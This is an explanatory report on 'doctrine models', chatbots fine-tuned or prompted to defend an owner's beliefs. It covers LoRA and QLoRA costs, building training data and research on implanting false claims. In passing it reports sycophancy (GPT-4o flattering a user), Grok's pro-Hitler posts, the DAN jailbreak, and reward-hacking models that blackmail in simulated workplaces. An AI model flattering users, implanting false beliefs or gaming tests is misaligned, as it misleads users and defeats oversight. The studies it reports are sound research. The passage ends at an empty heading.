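# Cheap personal fine-tuning and models trained to endorse their owners' beliefs

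## Fine-tuning, prompting and what makes a model self-validating

In the summer of 2025 Mike Adams, founder of the American website Natural News, launched Enoch, a chatbot that his company had spent about 20 months training on texts it had chosen. He asked it to "explain in detail why climate change is a junk science hoax". Posts from Brighteon, his media company, presented the nine-point answer as the work of an AI "trained on reality".

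Enoch is a doctrine model, a language model deliberately made to state and defend the beliefs of one person or group. Another is Neo-LLM, which learned from more than 100,000 Natural News articles. A doctrine model is self-validating when its makers or users treat its agreement as evidence that the doctrine is true, so the term describes how people use the answers. For example, a church could build a chatbot that explains its catechism and label it as such. That chatbot would be a doctrine model but not a self-validating one. It would become self-validating if someone posted its answers, which the church built it to give, to show that the catechism is correct.

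People use ordinary chatbots this way too. Tangermann, in *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions*, relays reporting by the Australian news site Crikey on people who hold long conversations with chatbots until they get agreement, then post the transcripts as "proof". Those chatbots can agree even if nobody has built a doctrine into them.

### How a chatbot is made

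The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a model as layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. Training sets these weights. The model makes a prediction, a program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats many times. The same set of weights stores facts, grammar, tone and opinions, and nobody can find a given opinion by reading them.

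In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, across a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which does little except continue the text it receives. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a base model that receives "What's the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because questions often come in lists. Base models are good mimics. Given 143 words of a new article, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, identified the journalist who wrote it. Many people on the open web argue that vaccines cause autism, and a base model can continue their posts about as readily as a textbook.

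Developers turn this mimic into an assistant through further stages of training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the next-word training on a much smaller set of dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI also had 40 contractors rank alternative answers, then trained the model towards the kind they ranked higher. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), pretraining supplies the general capabilities, while supervised fine-tuning mainly shapes how the model responds, including the persona it adopts.

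Doctrine models are probably easier to build because the pretraining text already contains the arguments for well-known creeds. Someone who wants a chatbot to defend one rarely has to teach it those arguments and mainly has to make it argue that way by default. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to chatbots' claims that they are or are not conscious. It argues that these claims come from post-training, where nobody checks them against the model's internal states. A chatbot's stated political opinions arise at least partly in the same way.

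Safety training is the part of post-training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and correct dangerous errors. A base model will explain how to make methamphetamine, but OpenAI trained ChatGPT to decline politely. Users looked for ways around this, the best known being the "DAN" prompt of December 2022, which told ChatGPT to play a character who could "do anything now". Developers responded by compiling large collections of such tricks and training against them. The resulting refusals are stored in the model's weights, so someone who can change the weights can also change the refusals.

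### Four routes to an agreeing model

The cheapest method is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins and that leaves its weights unchanged. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gives examples of ideological system prompts. Each is a paragraph of 70 to 250 words, written in the second person ("You believe...", "You hold that..."), that replaces the default prompt, and they range from hedged to hardline. A system prompt has an effect only while the operator keeps it in place, and users normally can't see it unless the operator publishes it.

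Such instructions can change a model's answers substantially. For *Assessing the system instruction vulnerabilities*, researchers told five leading models of 2024 to give incorrect answers to health questions in an authoritative, scientific tone, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. Later models vary considerably in how much a prompt sways them. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested models with a prompt favouring government power and scored their endorsement of actions that limit people's rights. Google's Gemma 3 rose nearly to the top of the five-point scale, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the least susceptible to steering. A model's starting score did not seem to predict how far it would move.

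Instructions can also push a model further than intended. In July 2025 the Grok bot on the social network X posted praise of Hitler during a 16-hour episode. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised update that had added lines such as "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Understanding AI suggests that other users made the problem worse, because they gave the pro-Hitler posts the most attention and the bot had access to a live feed of their tweets.

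With retrieval, a program searches a library for passages relevant to the user's question and inserts them into the model's prompt. The weights again don't change. The slant comes from whoever stocks the library, and changing the library can change the next answer. Users have a better chance of noticing this route than the others, because many retrieval systems list their sources. 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity* reported that the AI search tool on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, runs on Perplexity's technology. The Genetic Literacy Project's opinion piece *Truth Social rolled out an AI Chatbot* (2025) describes asking this tool how to deal with media bias. The tool recommended outlets from across the political spectrum, but four of the five sources it cited were Fox News articles. The reader could see those four articles, but one answer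 can't establish that anyone restricted the library, and a list of sources doesn't show what the library lacks.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. People can do this themselves with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. They can also pay for hosted fine-tuning on a provider's computers, where the provider can inspect the data and withdraw access. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classes fine-tuning as a permanent change, unlike a prompt typed for a single session. The change lasts until someone restores the original weights, which is easy with LoRA, a cheaper variant that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. The user of a fine-tuned chatbot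 sees nothing unusual, because fine-tuning adds no hidden prompt that could leak and no list of sources. A technician with both sets of weights could confirm that they differ, but would still have to test the model to find out how the difference affects its answers.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared how deeply prompting and fine-tuning implant false claims in a model. They tested 24 claims, ranging from plausible news items to the assertion that gravity follows an inverse cube law, mainly on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had another model write 20 system prompts, as convincing as possible, and kept the best one for each claim. For fine-tuning, they trained on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The two methods did about equally well in practical tasks. For example, a model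 that had absorbed the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F would use that temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven.

When a second model spent four turns arguing against the claim, prompted models often abandoned it, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade the challenger with details from the planted story. Telling a fine-tuned model that it had just been trained on something false and asking for its real view lowered agreement only slightly. Models held the absurd claims less firmly. One trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, not the connected belief systems or moral views that most doctrines consist of, so their result makes a durable doctrine model plausible but does not show that one is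 possible.

In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, Dennis Petri calls a worldview that a system prompt can install "a costume". Petri is a scholar of religious freedom who turned down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot. His comparison fits the evidence on prompting fairly well. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), which proposes giving AI systems an engineered worldview called Simulation Theology, starts with system prompts because they cost least. It treats them as weaker evidence than training, since a model can ignore a prompt or "merely play along". In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), persona prompts changed a model's tone strongly but its ideology less coherently. Few-shot prompting, or putting a few worked examples in the prompt, recovered most of the effect of fine-tuning on economics,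 the subject of the training examples, but fine-tuning moved the model further on other subjects. The costume comparison therefore seems to understate the effect of fine-tuning. Petri's broader point, that a system people can train to be reliably conservative is an instrument, not an oracle, holds for both methods.

The last route is to train a model from scratch on one's own corpus. The builder chooses everything that goes into the weights, the effects last as long as the model does, and outsiders have no original to compare it with. The obstacle is the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Adams says Enoch cost less than $2 million, which would pay for adapting someone else's model or training a much weaker one. Fine-tuning is therefore the realistic choice for a small group that wants a fluent chatbot with a lasting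 commitment to the group's views.

### Flattery and fixed belief

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users, regardless of the facts. For example, in May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, told ChatGPT that current science looked to him like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". The model, GPT-4o, called this incredibly insightful. Over the following weeks, it assured Brooks that the mathematical framework he was developing could break all known computer encryption. The framework was worthless, but Brooks began warning computer scientists.

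Nobody had trained GPT-4o on Brooks's theory. According to Understanding AI, part of the explanation is that a model predicts each answer from the conversation so far, so one flattering reply makes the next more likely. In one experiment, the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B at first disagreed with a simulated user who held dubious ideas about AI consciousness, but once it agreed, it kept agreeing. It is uncertain whether the same drift explains Brooks's case.

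A doctrine model works differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose two people ask, "Does the measles vaccine cause autism?" (Large studies have found no link.) One is a parent who has already mentioned being afraid of vaccines, and the other is a paediatrician who has called the idea a myth. Three chatbots would answer roughly as follows.

| Chatbot | Answer to the frightened parent | Answer to the paediatrician |
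|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Your concern is well founded; there may be a link | You are right, there is no link |
| Fixed to an anti-vaccine creed | Yes, it does | Yes, it does, and your profession has misled you |
| Accurate | No, it does not, and here is why people came to think so | No, it does not |

Someone who saw only the parent's conversation could not tell whether the chatbot was flattering the parent or repeating a fixed doctrine. Petri treats both kinds of chatbot as one product. He compares the planned conservative chatbot with one from Gloo, a faith technology company, which adjusts its spiritual answers to what each user already believes, and he describes both as machines built to tell people what they already think. That is true for a user who shares the creed, but a chatbot with a fixed creed will contradict an outsider and may, like the fine-tuned models of Slocum and colleagues,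 try to win the argument. Consistent answers are not necessarily true, since the accurate chatbot and the anti-vaccine one are equally consistent, and consistency shows only that the answer did not depend on who asked.

Real doctrine models can have both traits. Another prompt in the Brighteon posts asked Enoch how the "deep state, under Joe Biden" had tried to destroy General Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser. The answer placed the campaign under Biden's administration, but Flynn resigned and was prosecuted in 2017, during Trump's first term. The answer's hostility to the deep state may well come from Enoch's training, but the error about the president seems to come from deference to the prompt's wording, since no doctrine requires it. The climate prompt was just as leading, so the answer Adams posted cannot show how much of the agreement came from the training and how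 much from the question.

How much this matters depends partly on price, because individuals can't use a method that requires a laboratory's budget. It also depends on whether a model keeps to its trained doctrine on questions its training examples didn't cover, and on who has built such models and for whom. Users may become more certain of what they already believed, or they may be unaffected. Training a model not to correct its owner may also remove other behaviors, such as refusing dangerous requests.

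## What it costs to train a personal model

Training a small open-weight model on about 5,300 questions and answers now costs about $2 in computing. People mostly use the add-on method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A second technique stores the model's original weights less precisely so that training fits on a home graphics card.

### How LoRA works

A language model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. To produce an answer, it repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by one of these matrices to get a new list. If both lists have 4,096 entries, the matrix, W, holds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, and a model contains many such matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, and it must keep several working numbers for each one, such as a running average of recent adjustments. These working numbers take up more memory than the weights themselves.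 *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the total memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights this way at more than 780 GB, about six times the size of the model.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping W fixed and learning a correction to it. The corrected matrix is

W + BA

where A and B are two thin matrices. The builder decides how thin by choosing a number r, called the rank. With r = 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, while B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. A condenses the incoming list of 4,096 numbers to 16. B expands those 16 into 4,096 corrections, which the model adds to the output of W. Each thin matrix has 65,536 entries, so training sets 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.78%.

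B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the original. Training then runs as usual, except that it adjusts only A and B. Their product is a grid of 16.8 million changes, but these can't vary independently, because each row is a mixture of the same 16 patterns. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model takes only a few patterns, and their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices 12,288 entries wide.

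The resulting files are small. In *FinLoRA* (2024), a rank-8 add-on for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 had 4.72 million trained numbers, which would take up about 9 MB, roughly the size of a few photographs. An add-on needs the model it was made for, but many add-ons can share one copy. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 GB this way, against 35,000 GB for 100 complete copies.

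In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman (2025), at the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets despite training far fewer numbers, as long as the builder attached add-ons to all of the model's matrices. LoRA fell behind when a dataset held more information than the add-on could store. A few thousand answers about one creed should fit easily. Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) explains how to calculate the rank a dataset needs, and calls LoRA the predominant way to customise models in industry. However, Schulman's supervised tests measured how well a model predicts text, and a model could do well on them but still abandon a doctrine when a user argues against it.

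### Fitting the model on a home graphics card

LoRA still requires holding the original weights in memory, because the model uses them to produce each answer. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 8 billion weights take up 16 GB. At 4 bits per weight, they take up 4 GB.

The saving comes from rounding each weight to the nearest of the 16 values that four bits can represent. Thinking Machines' *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the example of storing 3.2 as 3 because the nearest available values are 3 and 4. Small errors like this accumulate as a calculation passes through the model's layers.

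Dettmers and colleagues limited the damage by dividing the weights into small blocks, giving each block its own scale, and placing the 16 values closest together near zero, where weights are most common. The program converts weights back to 16 bits whenever it calculates with them, and it keeps the add-on at 16 bits throughout. This method, called QLoRA, cut the memory needed to train the 65-billion-weight model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, and the model performed about as well as one trained at full precision. A version half that size took less than 12 hours to train on one consumer graphics card.

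*FinLoRA* measured the memory needed to train the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 with LoRA. Training took about 31 GB at 16 bits, more than most home graphics cards have, and about 8.3 GB at 4 bits, which fits on a 12 GB gaming card. Someone who owns such a card pays only for electricity, and no provider sees the training data. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies the 4-bit method to a problem in biology, also because it needs only one ordinary card.

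### The price of a hosted run

People without a suitable card, or who want a larger model, can pay a hosted service. These usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word:

cost = tokens in the dataset × passes × price per million tokens ÷ 1,000,000

A dataset of 5,300 question-and-answer pairs, each 200 tokens long (about 150 English words), contains 1.06 million tokens. Four passes, or runs through the whole dataset, bring the total to 4.24 million. Four is a little high, since a cost calculator from Sundial assumes three by default. The table uses the November 2026 prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, the price list for the company's fine-tuning service, Tinker.

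| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | $1.87 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | $1.50 | $6.36 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | $5.61 | $23.79 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $135.68 |

Inkling 2 Small has 74 times as many weights as Qwen3-8B but costs less than four times as much to train. This is because it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 17 billion of its weights for any one token.

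In 2023 David Rozado fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to give right-leaning answers. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT*, he put the computing cost at less than $300, and a forum post at Fourmilab puts his dataset at 5,282 pairs. His cost was up to 160 times the $1.87 for Qwen3-8B, but this comparison overstates how much the cost has fallen, because his figure included trials and testing as well as the final run, and his model was much larger. Twenty trial runs on Qwen3-8B would cost about $37.

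The price per token gives a fairer comparison. *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages* (Willison, 2023) describes how Ross Lazerowitz paid OpenAI $83.20 to train a model on 10.4 million tokens of his own workplace messages. That is $8 per million tokens, 18 times the current price for Qwen3-8B. Prices seem to have stopped falling for the smallest models, though. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that Tinker raised its price for training Qwen3-8B from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens in July 2026. Huynh also estimates that Tinker charges two to four times the raw computing cost for a small model, but he was writing for Beam, a cloud company with an interest in that comparison.

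More thorough training is affordable too. Slocum and colleagues used 80,000 documents for each false claim, half of them synthetic. If these averaged 500 tokens, one training pass would cost about $60 on Inkling 2 Small, and writing the synthetic half with the same model would cost about $20. A hobbyist could have afforded Rozado's $300 even in 2023. Since then, cost has probably changed less than which models people can train and how much they need to know to do it.

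### How much skill it takes

Training a large open-weight model used to require a specialist. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists what the work involved before Tinker existed: finding graphics cards, setting up software, hiring people to run it all, and working out why runs had failed. The company has an obvious interest in making this sound difficult. Rozado and Lazerowitz had avoided all of this work by uploading a file of examples to OpenAI's service, but they could train only the models OpenAI offered.

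Tinker brought similar convenience to large open-weight models. Thinking Machines, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, opened it to everyone on December 12, 2025, according to its announcement, *Tinker*. The customer writes a short program as though for a single processor, and the service spreads the work across many graphics cards. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) notes that this step normally takes highly specialised skills. Customers still need some Python, but the company publishes ready-made recipes for both people and coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs).

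In July 2026 the company released Inkling, an open-weight model it had trained from scratch. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes the model as "not the strongest overall model available today" but presents it as a good base for customisation. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, notes that the model's Apache 2.0 licence lets people alter and redistribute it.

To launch Inkling, Thinking Machines asked the model in plain language to fine-tune itself to never use the letter "e", which prompting alone could not reliably achieve. Inkling drafted a plan, wrote a test and training examples, and ran the job on Tinker using 233 lines of code and settings that it had written. It then loaded the new weights and answered without the letter. This was one success, chosen by the company that sells Tinker, on a goal that a program can check instantly. There is no such check for whether an answer is faithful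 to a creed. Even so, someone who can describe the model they want may no longer need to know how to train it.

*前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports a later demonstration of this kind of help, in which Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426. Inkling 2 Small wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own mistakes. The trained model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower than before. At Tinker's price for Qwen3.5-4B, $426 would pay for training on 578 million tokens, 136 times as many as in the worked example. A job that includes testing and comparison can therefore cost far more than a single run, even when no person does the work.

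### What remains costly

Good training data can cost more than the training. *Alignment, continued* reports that in 2023, Stanford researchers built Alpaca, an early low-cost chatbot, by spending about $500 on having an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples and less than $100 on computing. Data is cheaper for someone who already has a body of writing. In *Making PaulGPT*, a student describes collecting the investor Paul Graham's essays and using an OpenAI model to write a question for each paragraph, which produced about 5,000 examples for around 15 cents. A church could turn its archive of sermons into training data the same way.

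However, checking 5,300 example pairs at one minute each would take 88 hours. The effort may be worthwhile, since Dettmers and colleagues found that 9,000 good examples produced a better chatbot than 450,000 from a collection less suited to conversation. The wrong kind of data can also teach a model the wrong behavior. When Lazerowitz asked his model for a 500-word blog post, it replied, "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning," because it had learned from messages in which he answered colleagues.

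Testing takes judgement as well as money. Thinking Machines advises coding agents to set up the evaluation before they start training. For a doctrine model, that means writing questions the training examples don't cover, including hostile ones, and deciding what a faithful answer to each would be. Another language model, called an LLM judge, can score the answers cheaply. Dettmers and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human judges mostly agreed on which chatbots were better but sometimes disagreed strongly, so someone who knows the doctrine would still have to read a sample of the answers.

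Running a model for the public can soon cost more than training it. Rozado could not afford to host his model for general use. Inkling needs about 600 GB of graphics memory even when quantized to 4 bits, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, rents out a server for Inkling-Small at $22 an hour, or $528 a day. The charge stops when nobody is using the server.

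Sharing a server reduces the cost because, as Schulman notes, one machine can hold a single copy of a model along with many customers' add-ons and answer questions for all of them at once. Thinking Machines has begun to sell access to its Inkling models by the token, charging $1 per million output tokens for Inkling 2 Small. If a fine-tuned version cost the same, 10,000 people each asking ten questions a day would generate a daily bill of about $20 at 200 tokens per answer, or three times the cost of the original training run. The service is still in beta, with a waiting list for production use. People who want a model only for themselves can avoid these charges, because an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits will run on the same home graphics card that trained it.

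## How a doctrine is trained into a model

A group that wants its own chatbot usually has plenty of text, such as sermons, speeches or posts, but little of it is in question-and-answer form. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) found in *PoliTune* that training on unstructured text was an inefficient way to shift a model's political views. Builders therefore tend to turn the text into questions and answers first, and they usually have another language model do most of the conversion.

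### Turning texts into examples

David Rozado did much of this by hand for RightWingGPT. Rozado (2023) explains in *Danger in the Machine* that he had given ChatGPT 15 political questionnaires, 14 of which classed it as left-leaning. His aim for the new model, quoted in Marginal Revolution, was "roughly a mirror image" of ChatGPT that would be socially conservative, favour low taxes and military intervention, and be willing to trade some civil liberties for protection from crime. He put together 354 right-leaning answers to questionnaire items and 224 longer answers, partly inspired by writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. An OpenAI model then reworded these to produce the full set of 5,282 pairs, about nine versions of each original.

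Rewording adds examples but no new arguments. That is probably good enough for mainstream conservatism, which the model's earlier training data covers at length, but less so for a belief that contradicts most of that data. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents implanted false claims more deeply than paraphrases of a single description. When they replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones, keeping the amount of training the same, agreement with one far-fetched claim fell from 80% to 50%. Repeated documents still implanted more plausible claims.

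Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, used GPT-4 to generate almost all of their training data. They started with Pew Research survey questions, between 37 and 165 on each of six subjects. Given five questions at a time, GPT-4 wrote 20 more like them, and a program discarded any that overlapped too much with existing ones. Once there were about 1,000 questions per subject, GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each, with instructions not to name the leaning. A human annotator who read 180 of the answers judged 13% neutral and mostly agreed with the intended label on the rest.

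Agiza and colleagues built their training data from posts on Truth Social for the right and Democratic-leaning Reddit forums for the left. They used Llama 3 70B to remove posts that had no substance or were off-message, then to write a question that each remaining post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning question-answer pairs and 11,000 left-leaning ones, but the posts were often badly written, and the models trained on them wrote badly too. A version of Mistral 7B trained on the left-leaning set called itself a libertarian and ended its answer with a stray "can't afford it".

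They then had Llama 3 70B write new answers, using the posts only as seeds. These answers read much better, but they express a language model's approximation of a Truth Social user's views. A church that used this method would be training on a similar approximation of its catechism, which could be blander than the original or wrong on the points the church cares about most.

*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) stayed closer to real opinions by starting with 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians. GPT-4o rephrased the statements as personal views and wrote a neutral question for each. For example, "Abolish the death penalty" became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished", paired with the question "What is your stance on the death penalty?" Cleaning and removing duplicates left about 21,800 pairs.

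### The training objective

Supervised fine-tuning on these pairs uses the same next-word method as pretraining. Take a question x and an example answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The training program adjusts the weights to make the following number, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the example answer, given the question and the answer so far. Suppose an example answer reads "Taxation is theft", and the model gives "theft" a probability of 5%. That token adds 3.0 to the loss. After training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds only 0.7. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true, so the model is trained the same way on false answers as on true ones.

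Developers who fine-tune a model on conversations usually train it to predict only the answers, not the user's questions. This weakened the effect when Slocum and colleagues used invented conversations to implant false claims. Training on the user's words as well made the conversations about as effective as synthetic documents, presumably because the questions also took the claims for granted.

Supervised training shows a model what to say but never what to avoid. Preference training does both, by giving the model a favoured and a rejected answer to the same question. Agiza and colleagues used a common version called direct preference optimisation. Its loss for one pair is

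loss = −log σ(β × [gain(favoured) − gain(rejected)])

An answer's gain is its log probability under the model being trained minus its log probability under a copy frozen before this stage. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.1 here, controls how far training moves the model from the frozen copy.

At the start both gains are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the favoured answer about 148 times as likely and the rejected one 148 times less likely, the gains are +5 and −5, and the loss falls to 0.31. Only the difference between the gains matters, so the model can reduce the loss by becoming less likely to give the rejected answer, even if the favoured answer becomes no more likely.

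One of their right-leaning pairs is about how to check that sources are credible. The favoured answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer recommends cross-checking several outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites, and names the *New York Times* and the BBC. A model trained on this pair learns to favour particular sources and to avoid recommending checks that might expose a mistake in the doctrine.

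Agiza and colleagues had about 2,800 right-leaning pairs of this kind and 2,300 left-leaning ones. They report more coherent answers than from models trained on the raw posts, but the cleaner text may explain as much of the improvement as the preference method does.

### How far the models moved

RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-centre answers on questionnaires that Rozado had not used in training. The people he chose to test it agreed that it leaned right.

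Chen and colleagues measured the change more systematically, training Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 pairs with a single leaning on a single subject. GPT-4 labelled each answer left, neutral or right, and a model's score was the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones. Both models leaned left on most subjects before training, and both moved in the intended direction. GPT-3.5 moved more, and on some subjects its score rose by nearly 2, the largest change possible. Even 100 pairs, or 1,000 mixed into 52,000 ordinary examples, could shift Llama-2-7B's answers on subjects that the pairs did not cover.

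To check whether the models had merely learned phrases that GPT-4 rates as partisan, Chen and colleagues gave them the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a popular online test, and used the test's own scoring. The models moved in the same directions, and the shift also appeared when Claude 3 Sonnet was the judge. Both of the models they trained are now several generations old. Newer ones are probably no harder to move, since larger models in their experiments were more susceptible, and Slocum and colleagues also found that implanting claims worked better in larger models.

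These experiments only had to separate left from right, but real groups often differ from their neighbours on just a few points. Paschalides and colleagues tried to train models to hold five positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. They sorted politicians into these groups by the bills they had co-sponsored, then trained three small models in two stages, first towards a broad side and then towards one of the five positions. On the Political Compass, the gap between the progressive and centrist versions was 2.4 points with prompting alone and 7.4 points after fine-tuning.

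Neighbouring positions were much harder to separate. On the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10, the progressive and left-wing versions were 1.0 point apart and the two right-wing versions 1.9 points apart, and neither gap was statistically significant. Another test scored the models from 0 (most progressive) to 1 (most conservative) on their answers about whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills in Congress. The progressive version of Llama 3 scored 0.26 and the left-wing version 0.28. Real progressive politicians averaged 0.11 and left-wing ones 0.25, so the progressive version was much closer to the left-wing average than to the progressive one.

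One likely reason is that statements were labeled by speaker rather than by content, so the progressive training set included remarks that a moderate Democrat would also have made. A sect that split from its parent church over two points of doctrine would have the same problem if it trained on all of its sermons, because most of them would suit the parent church just as well. It would do better to write examples about the two points, and preference pairs that reject the parent church's answer seem well suited to this.

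### Holding a doctrine or reciting it

A model can give a doctrine's answers on a questionnaire but drop them when a user objects, although the models Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned mostly kept theirs. A model can also fail to apply the doctrine when a question depends on it but doesn't mention it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by asking the model trained on a false baking temperature to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Answers to such questions were generally consistent with the planted claim.

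Extra reasoning did not consistently lower a model's agreement with planted claims either. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen 3 32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and used four methods to make it reason longer and more critically. In one case, its reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, compared that with the planted 450°F, and settled on 450°F. Once the model had settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely switched to another.

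In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) got a very different result with Llama 3.3 70B, the main model Slocum and colleagues used. They trained it to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, with 300 questions and answers for each. Judges found that it took on the right identity 98% of the time. They then had the model assert a mistaken belief from the figure's era, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether", and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It defended the claim only 14% of the time, and often backed down while staying in character. It used the claim to answer a related question 35% of the time.

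A more thorough procedure strengthened the commitment. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a short account of each character's voice and worldview and had another model write answers based on it. They used preference training to favour these answers over the model's ordinary ones, then trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself. The resulting model defended its claims 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time. The smaller Qwen 3 8B, trained the same way, defended them 42% of the time.

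The two sets of experiments differ most obviously in their training data. The documents of Slocum and colleagues described a world in which one claim was true, including reasons for it and its consequences, while the basic Darwin model was trained on 300 answers in Darwin's voice. A hobbyist with a few thousand questions and answers is probably closer to the second case, and can expect a chatbot that states the doctrine fluently but often gives way under mild pressure. However, science has discarded the aether, and the model had already been trained on many texts saying so. Many religious and political claims have no expert consensus against them, so a model trained to endorse them may give way less easily.

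Truth probes provide some evidence from inside the models. These are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true or false. For the models of historical figures, basic fine-tuning moved the probe's scores for the mistaken beliefs only 5% of the way from its typical score for false statements to its typical score for true ones. Slocum and colleagues' probes mostly classed planted claims as true, but they did the same for prompted models, which abandoned the claims under pressure. A stricter probe could still pick out most of the fine-tuned falsehoods, though not the most plausible ones. Probe results are therefore weak evidence that a model is committed to a claim unless its behaviour agrees with them.

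*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a model trained on synthetic documents to believe a claim may still be role-playing, or may express the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues had tried to rule out role-play by telling an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true. It maintained the claim when questioned directly but abandoned it when told to scrutinise its reasoning, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept to theirs. The fine-tuned models were therefore probably not just pretending to believe those factual claims, but moral claims may behave differently.

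In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to instill a norm in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents. The documents argued that reward hacking, which means exploiting faulty tests to score well without doing the task, is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view when questioned directly, applied it in related contexts and defended it in debate, so by Slocum and colleagues' standards it had adopted the norm.

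They then rewarded the model for cheating on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Models that learn to cheat often misbehave in other ways too, for example by blackmailing people in simulated workplaces, apparently because they associate cheating with bad conduct in general. If the documents had replaced that association, learning to cheat should not have led to other misbehaviour. But the models trained on the documents misbehaved more than models that had learned to cheat without them, with average scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. Telling models during training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour in models that had never seen the documents.

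Jose and Stastny did succeed in using documents to connect reward hacking with particular ethical positions that the model had not linked to it before. The difficulty was in overriding an old association. This is one norm in one model, but it suggests that a doctrine model may endorse a new moral teaching in every conversation while the old associations remain in its weights. A group that kept training its chatbot on new material could accidentally bring the old associations back into its behavior.

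### Training on approval

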